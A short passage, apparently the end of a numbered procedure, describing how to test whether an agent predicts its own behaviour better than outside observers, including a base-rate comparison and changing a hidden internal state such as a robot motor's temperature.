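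4. Score everyone with the same penalty, and also score someone who only ever states the agent's past success rate.
5. If the agent wins, change something inside it that the outsiders cannot see, such as the temperature of a robot's motor, and check whether its predictions change in the right direction.
6. Repeat the test on later behaviour and in new conditions. Wherever an outsider does better, use the outsider's forecast to correct the self-model.
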